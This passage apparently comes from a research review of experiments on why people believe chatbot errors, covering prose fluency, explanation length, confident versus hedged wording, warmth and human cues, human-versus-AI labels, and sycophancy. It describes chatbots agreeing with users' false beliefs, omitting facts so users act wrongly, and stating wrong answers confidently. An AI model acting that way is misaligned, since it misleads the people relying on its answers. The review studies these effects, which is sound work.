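Chatbot answers often combine clear prose, certainty and length, but not always. In *Communication styles and reader preferences of LLM- and human-authored COVID-19 information explanations* (2025), the language models' explanations were less certain and harder to read than the human ones. Comparing machine text with human text therefore doesn't show which feature affects belief. The more useful experiments keep the answer fixed and change its wording.

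### Easy reading and judged truth

People tend to judge a statement as truer when it is easy to read, as they do when it is repeated. They notice the ease but often not its cause, so even something irrelevant, such as the colour of the letters, may make a statement seem truer.

Reber and Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, tested whether people are more likely to judge a statement true when it is easier to read. They showed 229 undergraduates 32 statements, such as "Osorno is in Chile", on a white screen. Some were in blue or red, which stood out clearly, and others were in green, yellow or light blue, which were harder to read. The students judged the harder-to-read statements true about as often as chance would predict, and the clearer ones significantly more often.

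Colour has no bearing on where Osorno is, so this is evidence that ease of reading alone can make a statement seem truer, but the effect was only about 0.13 standard deviations. Repetition usually has a larger effect. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) combined 182 studies of the effect of repetition.

The effect of colour contrast on belief may also be unreliable. In *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments*, Aktepe and Heck (2025) varied colour contrast in two experiments. People read the high-contrast statements faster, so the contrast did make reading easier, but they were no more likely to judge those statements true. When Aktepe and Heck combined their results with earlier ones, the effect looked less robust than researchers had thought.

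These experiments provide little evidence about chatbot prose, which is easy to read because of its word choice and structure. Well-organised prose could affect belief more than bright letters do, but it could also help readers understand a false claim well enough to see what is wrong with it.

People can also learn to distrust statements that are easy to process. In one experiment in *Reversing the Truth Effect*, participants were first trained on statements where the easy ones tended to be false, and afterwards they judged easy statements less true. In another, people who had learned this from colour contrast, which made statements easier or harder to read, applied it to statements they had seen before. Chatbot users might likewise learn to discount polished prose, but only if they find out when polished answers are wrong, which people who don't check answers rarely do.

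There is little direct evidence on chatbots. Participants in Huschens and colleagues' experiment found machine-written text clearer than Wikipedia's but no more trustworthy. McGrath and colleagues found no clear difference in how much people trusted or relied on false answers in ChatGPT's prose and in Google's snippets. Neither team compared polished and clumsy versions of the same error, which would be the most direct test.

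### Longer explanations

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, varied both length and certainty. Across three experiments, 179 people saw answers from GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 or GPT-4o to exam or trivia questions and estimated the probability that each answer was right. Each question's answer stayed the same across nine versions, which combined three levels of stated certainty ("sure", "somewhat sure" or "not sure") with a long explanation, a short one or none.

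People were more confident in answers with long explanations than with short ones (a Bayes factor of 25), and more confident with short explanations than with none (a Bayes factor above 100). The long explanations had a median length of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. Responses without an explanation were about nine words, such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]".

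Longer explanations did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones, but they made people more willing to accept both. The researchers measured the chance that a person rated a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, where guessing would give 50%. The figure was 54% for long explanations and 57% for answers without one (d′ of roughly 0.14 and 0.25). Both are close to guessing, and there was moderate evidence that the two did not differ.

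Many of the questions were too hard for the participants to judge. On the exam questions, they accepted the AI's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the AI's original answers to those questions were right 39% of the time. Self-rated expertise made no clear difference.

Part of the effect of length also came from content, because the models wrote each version separately and the longer ones gave more reasons. The reasons could also differ in quality. On a physics question about two carts that collide and stick together, the short confident explanation wrongly stated that collisions conserve velocity, while the long one correctly stated that carts stuck together must end up moving at the same velocity. A long article with the same reasons might have raised confidence just as much.

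In their follow-up to the statistics chatbot experiment, Li and colleagues found that learners with a less wordy chatbot were better at detecting errors that contained logical fallacies, though they did not use other resources more. This is compatible with Steyvers and colleagues' result. A reader can catch a fallacy from the text alone, and it is easier to find in a shorter answer. But a shorter answer will not help a reader notice that the chatbot has named the wrong composer if they have never heard of the right one.

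Extra words can also expose an error. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026), participants read recorded exchanges from a puzzle task in which a person described a piece and an AI picked it out and placed it on a board the person could not see. Participants took that person's point of view and decided whether to accept each move. Those who read the AI's original messages accepted 78.3% of wrong moves and 79.0% of correct ones, so they could not tell them apart. Another group read messages that described the chosen piece precisely and were about five words longer on average. This group accepted only 57.1% of wrong moves but still accepted 78.6% of correct ones.

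The description helped because people could compare it with the piece they had asked for, even though it did not make the AI sound less confident. The added length in Steyvers and colleagues' experiments gave people little they could check.

People can over-rely on short answers too. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), people who got answers without explanations or sources agreed with 78.2% of the wrong ones and 67.2% of the right ones. The researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong, so the wrong answers probably seemed more plausible, since even a one-line error can be very convincing if it matches what the reader would have guessed.

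### Confident and hedged versions

Expressed certainty strongly affected people's confidence in the model's answers in Steyvers and colleagues' experiments. Confidence was highest when the explanation was worded as "sure", lower for "somewhat sure" and lowest for "not sure". The Bayes factor for each step was above 100 in all three experiments. As with length, changing the wording could also change the reasons given, since some of the unsure explanations included grounds for doubting the answer.

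*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) tested the effect of opening phrases alone in a simulated trivia task. People relied on the AI 4% of the time when its answer began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's" and 88% for "I'm sure it's". All the published percentages are multiples of four, which suggests about 25 responses per phrase, so small differences between phrases mean little. The task also didn't use real chatbot answers, which would have given people more to judge by than the opening phrase.

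In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) varied how certain full AI explanations sounded while keeping their reasoning the same. Each of 800 people read one explanation of a moral judgement about a scenario with a picture. Most of the explanations contained an error the researchers had inserted: a missing step, a contradiction or an invented detail. The researchers used words such as "might" and "possibly" in the hedged versions and "definitely" and "obvious" in the confident ones.

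| Wording | Reported an error in the reasoning | Agreement with the judgement (1–7) | Trust in the system (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 50.4% | 3.70 | 2.56 |
| Neutral | 47.0% | 3.85 | 2.70 |
| Confident | 40.5% | 3.78 | 2.70 |

People who read the confident version reported fewer errors, but they did not agree with the judgement more or say they trusted the system more. Measuring only trust would therefore not have revealed the effect of tone.

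The result is less clear as a measure of how well people tell flawed explanations from sound ones. People reported an error in about 58% of the flawed explanations, which is higher than any row of the table, so the table's percentages seem to include explanations without errors. Confident wording may therefore have prevented some false alarms as well as hiding real errors. But it had its largest effect on missing steps, which people found hardest to notice regardless of wording, so it probably did lead them to miss some real errors.

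### Do hedges also put people off correct answers?

A hedge is useful if it makes people reject more wrong answers than correct ones. Kim, Liao and colleagues tested this in *Examining the Impact of Large Language Models' Uncertainty Expression on User Reliance* (2024). Of the 404 participants, 114 had no AI. Everyone answered eight yes-or-no medical questions and could look things up online. The AI answers came from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing in July 2023, and half of them were wrong.

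One group saw only plain answers. For a second group, half the answers began with a first-person hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems like", and for a third, half began with an impersonal one, such as "There is uncertainty, but it seems like". The researchers chose at random which answers to hedge, and the information was otherwise identical. Since each question had only two possible answers, the accuracy figures also show how often people accepted the AI's answers, and the d′ values below are calculated from those figures.

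| Group and answer | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hedges, plain answers | 88.5% | 67.0% | 0.76 |
| First-person hedges, plain answers | 92.2% | 56.4% | 1.26 |
| First-person hedges, hedged answers | 89.2% | 48.0% | 1.29 |
| Impersonal hedges, plain answers | 94.8% | 67.2% | 1.18 |
| Impersonal hedges, hedged answers | 83.1% | 52.0% | 0.91 |

Hedging reduced acceptance of correct answers by 3 points in the first-person group and almost 12 in the impersonal group. It reduced acceptance of wrong answers by more, about 8 and 15 points respectively. Within each group, people were no better at telling correct answers from wrong ones when the answers were hedged than when they were plain, as one would expect from hedges placed at random.

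Both groups that saw some hedges were nevertheless better at telling correct answers from wrong ones than the group that saw none. Seeing hedges may have prompted people to check. The first-person group reported searching the web for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of plain ones, compared with 19% of answers in the group without hedges. These comparisons are tentative because the split between correct and wrong answers was exploratory and there were only four wrong answers.

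First-person hedges also made people less willing to use the system in future, but impersonal hedges did not. Neither kind changed how human the system seemed.

The AI's high error rate made hedging look better than it would with a more accurate system. If a chatbot gave 5 wrong answers in 100 and put an impersonal hedge on every answer, these figures imply that people would reject about 11 more correct answers and fewer than one more wrong answer. If rejecting a correct answer were as harmful as accepting a wrong one, hedging every answer would help only when the chatbot was wrong more than about 43% of the time with impersonal hedges, or about 26% with first-person hedges. Both thresholds would be lower where a wrong answer could do serious harm, as with drug doses.

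Poelitz and colleagues tested whether better-placed hedges solve this problem, adding them to the messages that described the chosen puzzle piece. For one group, they used their knowledge of the correct piece to put hedges on about half of the wrong moves and none of the correct ones. For another, they placed hedges where the AI model's estimates showed high uncertainty.

| Message | Correct moves accepted | Wrong moves accepted |
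|---|---|---|
| Description only | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| Hedges on wrong moves only | 73.7% | 36.4% |
| Hedges based on the model's uncertainty | 60.1% | 50.2% |

Hedges on wrong moves improved people's decisions considerably. Hedges based on the model's uncertainty appear to have done more harm than good, because acceptance fell by 18.5 points for correct moves and only 6.9 for wrong ones. On these moves, the model's uncertainty identified its mistakes no better than chance. The messages were almost the same length in all three groups, so length does not explain the differences. But each group had only 42 people, who judged recorded exchanges, so the size of these effects is uncertain.

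Li and colleagues tested a chatbot that always expressed uncertainty. Learners adopted fewer of its wrong answers, but the effects on learning were mixed. Li and colleagues also raise the problem of learners no longer using the chatbot. Hedging every answer doesn't help learners tell which ones to check, and those who respond by ignoring the chatbot avoid its errors but also miss its correct explanations.

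### Is certainty part of the claim?

Strictly, "it is a sprain" and "it may be a sprain" make different claims, although this section has so far treated confident and hedged versions as different wordings of the same answer. If the ankle turns out to be broken, the first was false, while the second may have been a fair summary of what was known. Someone who hears "may be" and goes for an X-ray has understood the sentence correctly.

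Changing "may" to "is" changes what the reader is told, but researchers often treat certainty as style. In *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026), judges compared scientific findings written by people with language models' rewrites and chose the more confident version. The study describes the two versions as expressing the same underlying claim and differing only in style, which works for measuring whether a rewrite changes the apparent certainty.

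Studies that compare a chat with an article should treat certainty as part of the content and attach the same hedges to the same claims in both versions. If the chatbot says a drug is safe and the article says it is probably safe, greater belief in the chatbot does not show that the chat format had an effect, because the difference in certainty could explain it.

If a chatbot sounds equally confident whether it is right or wrong, its confident wording is only a matter of style and carries no information about accuracy. Readers who know this should ignore the wording, but they can't learn it from a single answer.

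The certainty expressed in an answer's wording can be informative if it matches the model's confidence. Steyvers and colleagues simulated this by keeping only the responses people gave when the wording happened to match the model's confidence. In that subset, people were better at judging which answers were right than people who saw the models' usual explanations. On the exam questions, their final answers were no more accurate, because knowing an answer is doubtful does not supply the correct one.

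The certainty a phrase conveys also depends on the language. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) reports that models hedge more in Japanese than in English. People relied heavily on confident wording in every language studied, but to significantly different degrees. A literal translation of a chatbot's answer may therefore convey a different degree of certainty to its readers.

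### Equally polished articles

In the earlier invented example, 40 of 100 people gave a wrong answer after reading an article and 48 gave it after a chat. Suppose the article and the chat used the same polished prose, and a clumsily written article with the same content would have misled only 36. Polish then accounts for 4 of the 40 wrong answers after the article. It may also account for 4 of the 48 after the chat, but not for the difference of 8, because both groups read the same prose.

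If researchers had compared the polished chat with the clumsy article, they would have found a gap of 12 and might have attributed all of it to the chat. They could easily make the same mistake when the chat and the article differ in length or certainty, as can happen when a chatbot writes its own answer and the article comes from somewhere else.

Fluency could still explain part of a format effect if the chat made identical words easier to read, or if polished wording added more to belief in a conversation. Anderl and colleagues found no sign that typed answers felt easier to read than encyclopedia pages, and none of these experiments tested whether polished wording has more effect in a chat.

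Polished prose could increase overreliance even if the conversational format had no effect. On the web, bad spelling and muddled sentences sometimes signal that a page is unreliable. Chatbot users lose that clue because a chatbot's false answers are usually as well written as its true ones. Readers of an article written by a language model would lose it too.

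## Do names, voices, warmth and other human cues add to belief?

A chatbot can compliment a person on a good question, which even an equally polished article can't do. Cues like this make people see a chatbot as more human and sometimes feel closer to it. There is much less evidence that they make people accept its errors. In the most direct test, people agreed with wrong answers more often when the chatbot was warm than when it was neutral, but this was a single experiment with 199 people. How capable people think a chatbot is seems to matter more than how human they think it is.

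### Two opposing predictions

Suppose a chatbot wrongly tells someone that a wild mushroom is safe to eat. In one version, it is called Alex, refers to itself as "I" and tells the person to enjoy dinner. In another, it has no name and gives the same answer in neutral prose. Two well-known ideas about how people treat machines lead to opposite predictions about which version more people will believe.

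People may apply social rules to computers without thinking about it, an idea usually traced to the communication researchers Clifford Nass and Youngme Moon. Sen and Lee (2026) draw on this idea in *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* to predict that people will judge a chatbot's behaviour much as they would a person's. If so, people should give Alex some of the good faith they extend to anyone friendly, and human cues should increase belief.

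The machine heuristic suggests that human cues reduce belief, because a name and a warm manner should undermine a machine's reputation for objectivity. *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026) gives two other reasons why people might give way more easily to a machine: a person who tries to change your mind can seem to threaten your freedom, and admitting a mistake to a person can mean losing face.

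Both ideas could be right, in which case their effects might cancel out. Human cues might also make people like a chatbot more without changing what they believe.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) defines anthropomorphism as attributing human-like properties to something that isn't human. Users do this, and it is distinct from personification, in which a designer gives a system human cues. Either can occur without the other.

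People often find chatbots human-like even when they have no name or face. Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025), in *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, had 1,100 people in ten countries talk with OpenAI's GPT-4o for about four minutes. Almost 68% found it somewhat or completely human-like. Asked what had made it seem human or not, 32% mentioned the flow of the conversation, 24% how well it understood their perspective and 23% the speed of its replies. Fewer than 0.5% mentioned warmth, consciousness or a soul. An experiment that adds a name and a smile to a chatbot may therefore change only a small part of what makes it seem human.

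Surveys can't show whether seeming human increases trust. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2025), in *Personality over Precision*, surveyed 173 Americans who used Google daily. Those who also used ChatGPT daily rated it as more human-like than less frequent users did (3.97 versus 3.03 out of five) and as more trustworthy (4.30 versus 3.47). Its human qualities may have made them trust it more, but people who already trusted ChatGPT may also have used it more and come to see it as more human.

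### The word "I", a voice and a body

The hedging experiment by Kim, Liao and colleagues tested the effect of the word "I" fairly cleanly, by showing some people first-person hedges and others impersonal ones. People who saw the first-person hedges accepted slightly fewer of the wrong answers (48% compared with 52%) and somewhat more of the correct ones.

People did 4 points better when the system used "I", but with about 97 people in each group and only four wrong answers per person, that gap could easily be due to chance. The pronoun didn't make the system seem more human, and it may be too weak a cue to matter when readers already know the answer comes from a chatbot.

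A voice and a body are much stronger cues. In *Trust by Interface*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2024) asked 16 people to look up health questions using a text chat, an Amazon smart speaker and a home-made talking robot, all running on GPT-4. People trusted the information from the text chat more than the information from the robot (p = .024). Trust in the smart speaker's information did not differ significantly from trust in either of the others.

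This is the opposite of what we would expect if human cues increased trust, but the evidence is weak. The researchers compared three pairs of interfaces, and a standard correction for multiple comparisons would raise the p-value to about .07. Participants also asked their own follow-up questions, so the answers they saw differed, and the researchers did not plant errors in those answers.

The interviews suggest a simpler explanation than the machine heuristic. Participants liked being able to reread the text, compare parts of it and decide what to ask next, and many were more used to getting health information in writing. The robot's voice and body had practical disadvantages, and a long numbered list is tedious to listen to from any speaker. Anderl and colleagues' participants caught fewer errors in speech than on an encyclopedia page. Speech could therefore reduce trust in a source while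 making its errors harder to notice.

### The same answers from a warm chatbot

Yazan and colleagues tested warmth more carefully in *The Decision to Verify*. They gave 199 people six difficult multiple-choice questions, such as which non-primate animals were the first to recognise themselves in a mirror. Each person saw a chatbot's answer to every question, with three answers right and three wrong.

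Half of the participants used a neutral chatbot and half used a warm one. To keep the information the same, the researchers had the warm chatbot rewrite the neutral chatbot's answers. Each warm answer began "Amazing question!", used emojis and emotional words, and ended with a friendly offer to explore the topic further. Participants could question the chatbot, search the web or use other AI tools, and they earned a small bonus for each question they answered correctly.

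The rewriting made the chatbot seem warmer, though the difference was not huge. People rated the warm chatbot's warmth 5.66 out of seven and the neutral chatbot's 4.78, which is already above the middle of the scale.

When the chatbot was wrong, its warmth had no detectable effect on how often people found the right answer (a log-odds difference of −0.29, p = .347). The estimate corresponds to multiplying the odds of finding the right answer by about 0.75. If someone had a 30% chance of finding it despite a neutral chatbot's wrong suggestion, they would have about a 24% chance with a warm one.

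The standard error was 0.30, so the 95% interval runs from about −0.88 to 0.30. In the same example, the chance of finding the right answer with a warm chatbot could range from 15% to 37%. Warmth could therefore have halved people's chance of finding the right answer or slightly improved it.

Agreement with the chatbot's wrong answers measures overreliance better than accuracy does, because each question had four options and a person could reject the chatbot's wrong answer but still choose another wrong one. This agreement did increase with warmth (estimate 0.72, standard error 0.33, p = .030), with the odds roughly doubling. If someone had a 40% chance of agreeing with a wrong answer in neutral prose, the chance would be about 58% with the warm version (interval 42% to 72%).

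In these examples, warmth adds 18 points of agreement with the chatbot's error. About 6 of those points come from people who would otherwise have been right, and the other 12 from people who would have picked a different wrong answer. The two results are consistent because only the first group changes the accuracy score.

Warmth seems to have made people more willing to accept the chatbot's answers, right or wrong, and there is little reason to think it made them worse at telling the two apart. Yazan and colleagues emphasise that the increase in agreement was statistically significant only when the chatbot was wrong, but the estimate for correct answers was almost the same (0.66, p = .057).

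The finding needs replication. The lower end of the interval is close to no effect, and the estimate for all answers together was not significant (0.47, p = .077). The researchers adjusted for participants' trust in chatbots, their confidence and how hard they thought each question was for the chatbot. Participants gave all of these ratings after seeing at least some of the answers. If warmth changed any of the ratings, adjusting for them could have made its effect look larger or smaller than it was.

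The warm answers also differed in more than warmth. They had an extra opening and closing, and "Amazing question!" is praise as well as friendliness. But the rewrites kept the claims the same. In studies of models trained to be warm, the training can change the answers themselves.

How warmth might have worked is unclear. It had no detectable effect on whether people consulted other sources. That depended mostly on the person, with 82 people checking websites on all six questions and 63 on none. Only seven people mentioned the chatbot's manner when explaining how they had decided what to trust. Three found its enthusiasm reassuring, and four saw it as a reason to trust the chatbot less, one of whom noted that it was often wrong despite being so cheerful. Yazan and colleagues think warmth nudged people without their noticing, particularly when sources disagreed, which is plausible but not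 something the experiment tested.

### Personality and apparent competence

Warmth is only one part of a chatbot's manner. In *Understanding the Effects of Conversational Agent Personality*, Byeon, Oh and Hsieh (2026) asked 190 people to rate the credibility of chatbot answers on a seven-point scale. The answers covered sights in Iceland, a spaghetti recipe and the plot of a film. GPT-4 had rewritten each one in the style of someone high or low in one of five personality traits.

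| Trait | High version | Low version |
|---|---|---|
| Conscientious | 5.57 | 3.85 |
| Agreeable | 4.83 | 3.81 |
| Extraverted | 4.71 | 5.34 |
| Neurotic | 4.58 | 5.20 |
| Open to experience | 4.87 | 5.06 |

All of these differences were significant except the last. People found agreeable answers more credible than disagreeable ones. The researchers had expected extraversion to help too, but people found extraverted answers less credible than reserved ones. Sounding sociable therefore doesn't reliably make an answer more believable. Someone who asks for a recipe, for example, may find chattiness distracting.

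The largest difference probably has little to do with personality. The researchers had asked GPT-4 to return the same information, but the highly conscientious answers averaged 208 words and the careless ones 141. The conscientious recipe had exact measurements and times, while the careless one had vague instructions such as chopping up a few cloves of garlic. Readers would have good reason to prefer the more detailed recipe regardless of its personality. The neurotic answers expressed worry about each step and repeatedly included "okay?", so expressed uncertainty may explain some of their disadvantage.

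The agreeable answers offer better evidence about friendliness, but the disagreeable versions were sceptical and dismissive, so the gap of about one point may come more from rudeness lowering credibility than from kindness raising it. None of the answers contained planted errors, and participants only read screenshots.

Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, varied warmth and competence together in live chats. Of their 115 participants, who were mostly young adults, 58 each talked with nine versions of Google's Gemini, one for each combination of minimal, medium or maximal warmth and competence.

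| Change from minimal to maximal | Effect on seeming human (1–7) | Effect on stated trust (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth | +1.31 | +0.60 |
| Competence | No significant effect | +2.31 |

Warmth made the chatbot seem more human, while competence mainly made people trust it. Warmth did increase stated trust a little, but almost all of that gain came between minimal and medium warmth. Making an already fairly friendly chatbot warmer may therefore add little trust.

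In some conditions of this experiment, the researchers told the chatbot to be less capable and coherent. This presumably made its answers worse as well as making it seem less competent, so people were right to trust the answers less. The researchers did not plant errors or measure whether anyone acted on an answer.

The other 57 participants got versions of the chatbot that differed in empathy. Trust rose by about half a point when the chatbot showed that it understood a user's state of mind. Appearing to share the user's feelings made it seem more human but had no significant effect on trust.

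### Entrusting points to a chatbot called Alex

In the largest test of combined cues, their second experiment, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues used real incentives and randomly assigned 2,400 people in six countries to one of four versions of a GPT-4o chatbot. All participants knew they were talking with an AI. The most human-like version had a local first name (Alex in English) and a human emoji, wrote informally and varied the speed and length of its replies. It was also warm, asked friendly follow-up questions and adapted to the user's style. The least human-like version had a robot emoji and a consistent, factual manner.

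The cues made the chatbot seem more human, by 0.39 points on a five-point scale, and people sent it more messages (0.25 standard deviations more). Participants then played a game in which they chose how many of 100 points to entrust to the chatbot. They gave the most and least human-like versions almost the same amount, a difference of 0.002 standard deviations.

This null result is more precise than many because about 600 people used each version. The true difference is unlikely to be more than about 0.11 standard deviations in either direction, which is strong evidence that human cues do not generally make people more willing to entrust something of value to a chatbot after a few minutes of casual talk.

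The study is weaker evidence about whether people believe a chatbot's errors. Participants chatted about everyday matters such as food, each conversation was different, and the researchers planted no false claims. Entrusting points to a chatbot also depends on whether people expect it to be generous, which is a different judgment from whether its information about a mushroom is accurate.

The average may also hide opposite effects in different countries. In Brazil, human cues increased stated trust and made people more likely to see the chatbot as a friend. In Japan, a version with the human name and style but little warmth reduced both. Some of these differences could be due to chance, because each version was tested on about 100 people per country and many outcomes were measured.

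### Telling people they are talking to a human

A label can change what people think the source is without changing the system behind it. Greussing and colleagues found that readers considered accurate text less credible from a chatbot than from a scientist. Two later experiments tested labels in live conversations meant to correct false beliefs.

In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025), 955 people described a conspiracy theory or another poorly supported belief they held. GPT-4o then argued against it in two rounds of conversation. The researchers told some people they were talking with an AI and others that it was an "expert". The model's tone was either neutral or human-like.

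Belief in conspiracy theories fell by about 10 points out of 100, and belief in the other claims fell by about 5. Neither the label nor the tone made a significant difference, alone or in combination (all p-values were above .25).

Not everyone believed the label. The researchers had never said outright that the expert was human. In closing comments, 45% of participants in that group clearly took the expert for a person, 21% suspected an AI, and the rest wrote too little to tell. Excluding those who suspected an AI did not change the result.

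The experiment was also large enough to detect a fairly modest effect. Boissin and colleagues estimated the gap between the two kinds of belief to within about 2.4 points. If they estimated the effect of the label about as precisely, they would probably have detected a difference of 3 or 4 points.

Ballot and colleagues ran a similar experiment on conspiracy theories about COVID-19 and did find a difference. Both debate groups argued with a chatbot that had the same instructions. Some people knew it was an AI, while others thought it was a communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker.

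| Group | Average change in belief | Moved from belief to doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Debate, human label | About −13 points | 18% |
| Debate, AI label | −7 points | 12% |
| No debate about the theory | +1 point | Fewer than 1% |

The human label reduced belief by 5.88 points more than the AI label (95% interval 2.58 to 9.17), the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. The two labels did not differ significantly in how many people moved from belief to doubt (p = .13).

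The advantage of the human label may be smaller than it looks, because the researchers excluded 87 people who doubted that their partner was human. This removed roughly a third of that group, leaving about 180 people, with no matching exclusions from the AI group. People who see through a deception may also be harder to persuade. Including the 87 would reduce the advantage to about 4 points if they had changed their minds as much as the AI group did, and to below 2 if they had not changed their minds at all.

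The exclusions can't fully explain why the two experiments disagree, since Boissin and colleagues found no effect even without the doubters. Ballot and colleagues suggest that people are warier of AI when their health is involved, and that attitudes towards chatbots in general have become more negative. Either could be right. Expertise is a less likely explanation, because the label "trainee social worker" was as effective as the other human labels.

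The health experiment also counts against the machine heuristic. People saw the partner labeled as AI as about half a standard deviation less neutral than the partner labeled as human. They also found it slightly more threatening to their freedom and self-image. Within the AI group, people who thought of machines as objective changed their minds more, but they answered the questions about machines after the debate, so being persuaded may have improved their opinion of machines.

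The chatbot in both experiments argued against false beliefs. If an AI label makes people resist correct arguments, it may also make them resist incorrect ones. A chatbot that passes for a person would then be more dangerous than one labeled as AI. Neither experiment tested this, because neither presented people with incorrect arguments.

### Believing that a chatbot thinks or feels

Researchers who study how people perceive minds distinguish the capacity to think, which includes planning, remembering and reasoning, from the capacity to feel, which includes pleasure, fear and guilt. Human cues could suggest either, but only the capacity to think gives a person a reason to believe an answer.

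In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) tested which of the mental states people attribute to ChatGPT are associated with taking its advice. They asked 410 Americans 40 questions about which of two countries had the larger or smaller population. After each answer, participants saw an answer presented as ChatGPT's and could change their own. The advice came from people who had answered the questions earlier, and it was right about 62% of the time, no more often than the participants were.

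When the advice conflicted with their own answer, people switched 58% of the time, but their accuracy hardly changed, rising from 62.7% to 63.1%. These figures imply that they accepted about 60% of the conflicting advice when it was right and 57% when it was wrong. People therefore often followed wrong advice even though it had almost no human cues, being a single line that named a country.

Participants also rated how capable ChatGPT was of various mental states, from 1 to 100. They gave it an average of 59 for intelligence and 12 for feeling. People who rated its intelligence 10 points higher took its advice about 3 percentage points more often. Those who rated its capacity for feeling higher took its advice slightly less often.

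People who thought ChatGPT might be conscious said they trusted it more in general (correlation 0.25), but they were no more likely to take its advice (−0.10). If researchers had asked only about trust, they could have concluded that attributing consciousness to AI leads to overreliance.

These are correlations, because the researchers did not vary how intelligent or sensitive ChatGPT seemed. People who know little geography might both admire ChatGPT more and need more help. The task was also purely factual, and people might give more weight to a chatbot's apparent feelings when they ask about a relationship. But the pattern would explain why the human cues in Schimmelpfennig and colleagues' game did not increase trust. They made the chatbot seem more human, but not more intelligent or competent.

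In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) varied what people believed about language models by showing them videos of up to five minutes that presented the models as machines, tools or companions. In an experiment with 470 people, those who saw the companion video credited the models with more mental capacities than the other groups did. The machine video neither raised nor lowered the mental capacities people credited to the models.

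In a second experiment with 604 people, the machine video, which explained how models generate text, made participants less likely to rely on answers that contradicted themselves. It may have helped by teaching people how errors arise, which removing a chatbot's name and emojis would not do.

### Do human cues change reliance or mainly liking?

The experiments that varied human cues differ in how well they controlled the answers, and few of them included errors.

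| Experiment | Human cue | Were the answers the same? | Were any wrong? | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | The word "I" | Yes, apart from the hedge | Half | No clear difference |
| Yazan and colleagues | Warm manner | Same information, reworded | Half | More agreement with errors |
| Sun and colleagues | Voice and robot body | No | None planted | Less stated trust in the robot than in text |
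| Byeon and colleagues | Personality | No, the detail varied | None planted | Credibility rose or fell depending on the trait |
| Kadambi and colleagues | Warmth | No | None planted | Slightly more stated trust |
| Schimmelpfennig and colleagues | Name, style and warmth | No, open conversation | None planted | More messages, no more points entrusted |
| Boissin and colleagues | Human label and tone | Same aims, live replies | None planted | No clear difference |
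| Ballot and colleagues | Human label | Same instructions, live replies | None planted | More persuasion |

Only the first two experiments kept the information the same, included wrong answers and recorded which answers people chose. One found no clear effect of the word "I", and the other found that warmth increased agreement with errors. The evidence that human cues increase overreliance therefore comes mainly from one result with a p-value of .030.

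The case that human cues mainly affect liking is stronger but indirect. The cues consistently made chatbots seem more human and led people to write more. They had smaller and less consistent effects on stated trust, and no average effect on trust when points were at stake. But these studies were not about false claims, and their results don't rule out a small effect on reliance.

The results fit neither of the two opposing predictions well. The version with a name, a human style and a warm manner did not earn more trust in the game, as it should have if people simply treated friendly machines as friendly people. If people credited machines with special objectivity, the AI label should have made the chatbot seem more neutral, but it did not. People seem to judge a source by whether it knows what it is talking about, and most human cues are little help with that. A title such as "Dr." could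 have more effect than a first name because it implies expertise.

But most of these conversations lasted only minutes, and liking may matter more once a relationship develops. Sen and Lee had 120 people make small talk with a friendly chatbot called Drew, which then told them something false about health, for example that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. Later Drew, an expert chatbot or a web page corrected the claim. All three corrections reduced belief about equally. People who felt closer to Drew changed their minds more when Drew made the correction, but not when the expert chatbot or web page did.

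If feeling close to a chatbot makes people more likely to accept its correction, it might also make them more likely to accept the original error. Sen and Lee could not test this because every participant talked to the same friendly chatbot, Drew. Comparing Drew with a colder version that made the same claim about spinach would have shown whether the small talk made the error more believable.

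## Does agreeing with the user add to belief?

People are surer of a mistaken view after a chatbot agrees with it than after a chatbot disagrees. But reading an article that supports their view could have the same effect, and experiments so far don't show whether a chat adds to that effect. In most of these experiments, the agreeing and disagreeing chatbots also gave people different information, so the results don't separate the effect of agreement from that of misinformation.

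### Praise, validation and agreement

Sycophancy is the hardest candidate cause to separate from content, because a chatbot can't agree with a false belief without making or supporting a false claim. A name or a warm manner is easier to separate, since a designer can add either one without changing the chatbot's answers.

Suppose a woman with a cold tells a chatbot that she feels miserable and is sure her leftover antibiotics will cure it. They won't, because viruses cause colds. The chatbot could praise her for taking her health seriously, validate her feelings by saying that colds are wretched, or agree that the antibiotics will help. A researcher could add or remove the praise and validation without changing the medical claim, since both can accompany a correct answer. But agreement is itself the medical claim, so removing it changes what she is told about antibiotics. If the chatbot disagrees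 and she doesn't take the tablets, the reason may simply be that she has learned they won't cure a cold.

A chatbot can also agree with a user by choosing which facts to mention. If a user with a cold thinks antibiotics will help, the chatbot might say that antibiotics cure some chest infections, which is true, and leave out that they do nothing for colds. A fact-checker would find no false sentence in that answer, but the user could still take antibiotics because of it.

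These forms of sycophancy may have different effects. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) describes a study of self-driving cars by Sun and Wang (2026), in which agreement without flattery increased people's trust in AI but barely changed their attitudes to the cars.

### Advice about quarrels

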